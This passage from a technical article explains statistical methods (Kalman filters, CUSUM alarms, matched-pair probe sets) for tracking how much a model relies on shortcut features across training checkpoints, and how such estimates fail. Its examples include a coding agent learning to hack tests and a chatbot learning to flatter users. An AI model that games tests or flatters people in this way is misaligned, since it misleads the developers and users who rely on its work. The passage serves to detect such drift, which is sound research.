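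Most importantly, the two alarms need the same false-alarm rate. Suppose a model praises itself in 2% of answers before drift and 8% afterwards, and the developer samples 50 answers per checkpoint. An alarm that requires self-praise in at least 20% of the sample, or ten answers, would go off at only about one in 177 checkpoints after the change. A CUSUM designed for these two rates, which adds up their log-likelihood ratio, could detect the change in about 3.5 checkpoints while averaging at least 2,100 checkpoints between false alarms.

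That comparison overstates the CUSUM's advantage, because the plain threshold is far too strict. If the plain rule goes off at six self-praising answers out of 50, it also averages about 2,100 checkpoints between false alarms and detects the change in 4.8 checkpoints on average. The gain from accumulating evidence is then a little over one checkpoint. It would be larger for smaller changes and would disappear for a hack that spreads within one checkpoint interval.

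A learned detector would be another method to compare. In *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect from a filter's innovations whether the filter still suits the system it is tracking. They argue that standard change-point methods can react to harmless fluctuations. They trained the detector on simulated sequences that included changes, so using one here would require many training runs with known drift onsets, which CHERRL could in principle supply.

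Widely spaced checkpoints are also less of a problem in reinforcement learning, because the model writes new answers at every step. A developer can run a CUSUM on the rate of a suspected feature in those answers, with no extra generation, and save a checkpoint for paired testing as soon as the sum starts to rise. For words on HealthBench, this would give a measurement at each of the 18 steps over which the share rose from 20% to 60%. Ordinary fine-tuning on fixed examples doesn't generate answers during training, so the developer has to save checkpoints often enough to catch the drift.

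## What can make the estimated trajectory wrong?

A coefficient can move and set off an alarm even though the model's reliance on the feature hasn't changed. It can also stay where it was when reliance does change. Either error may come from the probe set, the scale of measurement or the filter's settings, and the interval around the estimate often stays narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

### Features that always occur together

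Suppose the fan site's software adds both the FilmClub tag and a link back to the site, and a developer builds the probe set from unedited reviews. Each review then has both features or neither. A classifier with a reliance of 0.60 on the tag and zero on the link gives these reviews the same scores as one with zero on the tag and 0.60 on the link, or one with 0.30 on each. Ordinary least squares therefore has no unique solution, even if the developer adds more unedited reviews.

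A Kalman filter still returns two coefficients, but its starting variances and process noise, not the measurements, determine how it divides each innovation between them. If both estimates start at zero and these settings are equal for the tag and the link, the filter splits a total of 0.60 into 0.30 and 0.30. If the tag's settings are four times the link's, it assigns 0.48 to the tag and 0.12 to the link.

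Whether the intervals reveal this depends on the process noise. With a starting variance of 0.04 and process noise of 0.01 for each coefficient, and an exact measurement of the total, the estimate for the tag is 0.30 ± 0.42 after five checkpoints and 0.30 ± 0.68 after twenty, and the widening interval is a useful warning. With the process noise set to zero, the estimate stays at 0.30 ± 0.28. If the classifier relies only on the tag, the true value is 0.60, which is outside that interval.

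Checking the filter's predictions doesn't reveal a wrong split of the total, because every split predicts the scores equally well. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) proves a related result for regressions that update with each new observation: the prediction error converges to zero whether or not the inputs vary enough to identify the coefficients. According to *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning* (2022), sufficient variation, called persistent excitation, guarantees that the estimation problem has a well-defined solution but not that the error is small. For example, a regression can separate two features with a correlation of 0.99, but each coefficient's variance is about 50 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated.

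The remedy is to add and remove the tag and the link separately in the probe set, as in a factorial design. The developer controls the probe set, so this works even if the two always occur together in the training data. The training data can't determine how the model divides its reliance between them because, as Fel and colleagues point out, two features that reduce the loss equally well are equally good under the training objective.

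Some features are hard to edit separately, such as a review's length and its amount of detail. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a check for correlated features in a regression that predicts a language model's activations. The check removes each of two features alone, then both together, and compares the increases in error. A developer can do the same with a regression that predicts the classifier's scores. If removing either feature alone barely increases the error but removing both increases it substantially, the probe set can't separate their effects, and the developer should report only the combined effect.

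### Shortcuts nobody listed

A regression can estimate coefficients only for the features it includes. Suppose the classifier starts to favour long reviews during fine-tuning, but the regression omits length. In an unedited probe set, 70% of tagged reviews and 30% of untagged ones are long. If being long comes to add 0.30 to a review's score, the average score of tagged reviews will rise by 0.30 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.12 more than that of untagged ones. The estimated reliance on the tag then rises from, say, 0.10 to 0.22, although the tag's effect has not changed. The filter's innovations look exactly as they would if reliance on the tag had drifted.

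Matched pairs avoid this error because both copies of a review have the same length. In a balanced design, length is unrelated to the tag, so its effect adds to the residuals instead. Suppose the opinion changes the score by 0.50 and the tag by 0.10, half of the reviews are long, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 0.10. As the effect of length grows from zero to 0.30, the share of variance that the regression explains falls from 87% to 67%. A developer can plot this share at each checkpoint and read the reviews with the largest residuals to see what they have in common.

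*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports this kind of check. It regresses language models' log-probabilities for words on how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to the context. For each stage of training, it gives the proportion of variance explained as well as the coefficients. It also refits the regressions with word statistics from a different body of text to see whether the patterns depend on the choice of text.

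Residual checks miss several kinds of shortcut. If an unlisted feature always accompanies a listed one, the listed feature's coefficient absorbs its whole effect and the fit stays good. A feature that never varies in the probe set, such as a watermark that none of the probe reviews contain, has no effect on the residuals. Residual checks also miss reliance on length if the regression gives each review its own intercept. All versions of a review have the same length, so the intercepts absorb its effect, and the developer should also check whether the spread of the intercepts has grown.

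Larger residuals also don't identify the cause, which could be a new shortcut or an interaction between listed features. Automated shortcut discovery can suggest candidates, but adding them to an unbalanced regression changes the meaning of the existing coefficients. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) relates features of models' written reasoning to the accuracy of their answers, first separately and then jointly. The effects were typically smaller in the joint regressions, and some trends differed for features that often occurred in the same reasoning. A developer who adds a feature during a run should therefore refit the earlier checkpoints with the new list, or the change of list may look like drift.

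### Growing confidence

Fine-tuning often makes a classifier more confident. Let the opinion and the tag each take the values +1 and −1, and suppose that their coefficients in the logit are 2 and 1. If further training doubles every logit, the coefficients become 4 and 2. The classifier gives the same answers as before, and the opinion still counts twice as much as the tag. Whether reliance on the tag has changed depends on the scale:

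| Measure of reliance on the tag | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient in the logit | 1 | 2 |
| Coefficient divided by the opinion's | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average change in P(positive) when the tag is added | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Share of answers that the tag changes | 0 | 0 |

An alarm on the coefficient would indicate that reliance had doubled, but one on the probability would indicate that it had almost halved, because the classifier's outputs are now closer to 0 or 1.

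A further problem arises when the developer sees only yes-or-no answers and estimates the coefficients by logistic regression. Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, explains it with an unobserved continuous score. The outcome is "yes" when the score is above zero, and the score depends on the listed features, the unlisted ones and random error. Yes-or-no data don't reveal the scale of this score, so logistic regression fixes the variance of everything unexplained at 3.29. If an unlisted feature adds to the unexplained variation, all the estimated coefficients shrink to compensate. For a listed feature with coefficient β₁ and an unrelated, unlisted one with coefficient β₂ and variance V, the estimate is approximately:

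b₁ = β₁ √(3.29/(3.29 + β₂²V))

Omitting an unrelated feature from a linear regression causes no such bias. In Mood's simulations, with a true β₁ of 1 and V equal to 1, the average estimate was 0.95 when β₂ was 0.5, and 0.61 when β₂ was 2. For the second case, the approximation gives 0.67, so it understates the bias. Coefficients from different groups or points in time are hard to compare because the amount of unexplained variation may differ. Growing reliance on an unlisted shortcut could make reliance on every listed feature appear to fall.

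Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, accept the mathematics but argue that the worry is usually misplaced. They treat the unobserved score as only a mathematical device when a researcher cares about the yes-or-no outcome, and say that a researcher who cares about the score should measure it better. Social scientists often can't, but anyone with access to a classifier's outputs can record the logit and fit an ordinary linear regression to it. That removes the bias Mood describes, though the coefficients still double when all the logits double.

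Dividing by the opinion's coefficient corrects for the doubling, but the ratio can also rise because the classifier relies less on the opinion, the core feature. If the tag's coefficient stayed at 1 while the opinion's fell from 4.4 to 2.4, as it did between checkpoints A and B, the ratio would rise from 0.23 to 0.42. The ratio also becomes very noisy when the opinion's coefficient is close to zero. The standard deviation of the logits over a fixed probe set is a steadier denominator. In the doubling example, dividing the tag's coefficient by this standard deviation gives 0.45 both before and after.

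Unrelated, unlisted features have little effect on the average change in probability. In one of Mood's examples, adding an unrelated second variable raised the first variable's coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01 but left its average effect on the probability at 0.14. Long and Mustillo (2021) develop methods for comparing groups on this scale in *Using Predictions and Marginal Effects to Compare Groups in Regression Models*. Matched pairs already give an average change in probability without a regression model. This measure still changes as the model grows more confident, so a developer should plot it alongside the standardised logit coefficient.

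### A process variance of zero

Maximum likelihood often estimates the process noise Q as exactly zero when real changes are small compared with measurement error. The filter then treats reliance as constant and smooths real drift away. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, studied how often this happens. For the local level model, the probability depends on:

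λ = T√(Q/R)

T is the number of measurements. The table applies their results to a run with 20 checkpoints and real changes of 0.02 per checkpoint, using the unpaired test from earlier. They tested the two versions of maximum likelihood that Proietti and Luati compared, one that fits the starting level and one that treats it as unknown.

| Inputs per arm | λ | Q estimated as zero, starting level fitted | Q estimated as zero, starting level unknown | Q estimated as zero, Stock and Watson's correction |
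|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 4 | 72% | 40% | 29% |
| 200 | 8 | 42% | 19% | 13% |
| 450 | 12 | 24% | 9% | 6% |
| 1,250 | 20 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

These percentages come from simulated series of 500 points, so they are only a rough guide for 20 checkpoints. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component*, had already found that the treatment of the starting level was crucial. Larger tests help, and saving twice as many checkpoints from the same run helps as much as doubling the inputs per arm, since either raises λ by a factor of √2.

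With Q set to zero, the estimate at the last checkpoint is a plain average of all the measurements. In the 50-input case, its calculated standard error is 0.022, but its typical error is 0.054 when reliance follows the random walk. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true value only about 58% of the time. Coverage would probably be somewhat better in the runs where maximum likelihood gives a Q of zero, because reliance tends to have moved less in those runs. A filter with the correct Q has a typical error of 0.043, so setting Q to zero makes the estimate only moderately worse, and the main problem is that the interval is too narrow. Stenlund and Gustafsson (2002) note in *Avoiding Windup in Recursive Parameter Estimation* that the variance a filter calculates is its real error variance only if the chosen Q is the true one.

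Stock and Watson's correction starts from a test of whether the coefficient is constant. One version of the test splits the series in two at each date in a central range, computes an F statistic for how much better two averages fit than one, and keeps the largest. Larger values of λ tend to produce larger statistics, and the estimate is the λ whose median statistic equals the observed one. The estimate is therefore as likely to be too high as too low. A statistic of 5.0 lies between the medians for λ = 4 (4.848) and λ = 5 (5.689), and interpolation gives an estimate of 4.18. With 20 checkpoints and a measurement error of 0.10, this corresponds to real changes of 4.18 × 0.10/20 = 0.021 per checkpoint.

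They applied the method to growth in US output per person from 1947 to 1995. Maximum likelihood with a fitted starting level estimated zero variance for the changes in trend growth, which implies constant trend growth of 1.8% a year. The largest of their corrected estimates implied that trend growth fell from about 2.25% in the 1950s to 1.36% in the early 1990s. But the 90% confidence interval for the size of the changes still included zero, so 195 quarters of data were not enough to establish that trend growth had changed.

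The correction is less efficient than maximum likelihood when changes are large, and it is easy to misapply. *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (Buncic, 2021) found that a faulty version of the correction had produced spuriously large estimates of drift in a widely used model of interest rates. The proper version gave much smaller estimates, which were exactly zero for the euro area, the UK and Canada.

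Another option is to use a prior that makes zero unlikely. Gelman (2011) argues that a variance estimate of zero usually means that the data contain little information about the variance, rather than strong evidence that it is tiny. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, propose a penalty for models of grouped data. Applied to the filter, it would mean maximising:

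ln L(Q) + ½ ln Q

The second term, the penalty, falls without limit as Q approaches zero, so the estimate is always positive. A positive estimate is therefore not evidence of drift. In the grouped-data models, the estimate is about one standard error above zero when maximum likelihood gives zero.

Priors can also allow too much change when there are many coefficients. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Knaus (2022), in *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models*, simulated a regression in which one coefficient changed and two stayed constant. When they raised the assumed process variance of the constant coefficients from 0.000001 to 0.001, the intervals became much wider and no longer showed whether those coefficients were constant. In a model of US inflation, only one of 18 coefficients changed. They recommend priors that can shrink a variance towards zero, and they criticise the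 popular inverse gamma prior because it can't. A developer who tracks 20 features, most of which probably don't drift, faces a similar problem.

Unlike a prior, repeated runs add data about Q. If several runs use the same recipe, the developer can add their log-likelihoods and estimate a single Q. With exact measurements, using five runs of 20 checkpoints instead of one would reduce the standard error of the typical change from 16% of its value to 7%. A new run could still drift much faster than the earlier ones, for example if its data contain a shortcut that was absent from theirs.

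### Opposite effects in different inputs

An average effect always depends on the group, as Kuha and Mills emphasise, so a reliance estimate needs a description of the probe set. Suppose that, through fine-tuning, the tag comes to raise the score of short reviews by 0.30 and lower the score of long ones by 0.30. If half of the probe reviews are short, the tag's average effect is zero at every checkpoint. The filter will then estimate reliance as zero, and a larger probe set will narrow the interval around zero. If 80% of the reviews are short, the average is 0.18.

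Pooling can also hide a relationship by mixing groups with different averages. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examined statistics of a model's activations across several African languages. One statistic had a pooled correlation of −0.009 with an outcome measure, and −0.127 after controlling for language. Another's correlation fell from 0.296 to 0.061 with the same control. Someone choosing features by pooled correlation would have kept the second and discarded the first, although the first had the stronger relationship within languages. Matched pairs prevent this mixing, but they don't stop opposite effects from cancelling.

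If the developer suspects that length matters, an interaction between the tag and length will reveal the two effects. For a graded feature, the regression should include a separate coefficient for each level. If the score rises from short to medium reviews and falls by the same amount from medium to long ones, a straight line through the three has a slope of zero.

The spread of the paired differences can reveal conditional reliance even when nobody has identified the condition. A frozen classifier gives the same difference dᵢ each time it scores a given pair of reviews, so variation in dᵢ across pairs reflects real variation in the tag's effect, provided the edit changes only the tag. In the example, the mean of dᵢ is zero but its standard deviation is 0.30. When a model samples its answers, sampling noise also widens the spread. The developer can then measure each difference twice, using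 independent samples, and average the product of the two measurements, dᵢdᵢ′, across pairs. This estimates the mean squared effect without the bias from sampling noise.

A filter can track the mean squared effect alongside the average effect. If the mean square rises while the average stays flat, the developer can compare the reviews with the largest positive and negative differences to look for the condition that separates them. But tracking groups separately makes each estimate less precise. Dividing 5,000 matched pairs among ten groups raises the standard error from 0.005 to about 0.016 in each group.

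### Inputs that change with the model

In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs can become part of its later inputs, as when a coding agent sees its own failed attempts. Suppose that mentioning a test function in the prompt raises the agent's rate of hacking by 30 percentage points after a failed attempt and by 2 points otherwise. At first, half of the situations in the training logs follow a failure, so the average effect is 16 points. Once the agent has improved and only 10% follow a failure, the average is 4.8 points. Measured reliance has fallen by 70%, although the agent would respond to any given situation as before.

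A model's growing reliance on a feature can also change its inputs, which violates an assumption behind most of these methods. Stock and Watson's results allow measurement errors to affect later inputs, but don't allow changes in the coefficients to do so. For example, if an agent becomes more likely to hack when it sees its own earlier hack, its logs will contain more hacks, and the coefficient will rise together with the share of inputs that contain an earlier hack.

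Training may also remove the variation needed for a regression. Suppose a chatbot learns to praise the user in its first reply, and a developer wants to know how that praise affects the rest of the conversation. If 99% of the logged conversations contain praise, the variance of the estimated effect is about 25 times as large as it would be if half did, for the same number of conversations. The filter will therefore depend more on its prior when nearly every conversation contains praise.

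A fixed probe set avoids these problems. For an agent, it should contain saved situations, including earlier attempts and their results, so that every checkpoint responds to the same history. In the coding example, a set in which half of the situations follow a failure would give 16 points at both times. Developers can still use the logs to measure how often each situation now occurs, and reweight the probe results to match. They should keep the probe set and its scores out of training, because a measure may stop reflecting what they built it to measure once they use it as a training target.

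Saved situations can become dated. A later checkpoint might never produce the clumsy attempts of an early one, so its response to them may be a poor guide to its current behaviour. The developer can periodically collect new situations, make matched pairs from them and run the saved earlier checkpoints on those pairs too. This gives the new set its own complete trajectory, which the developer can compare with the old one without joining the two.
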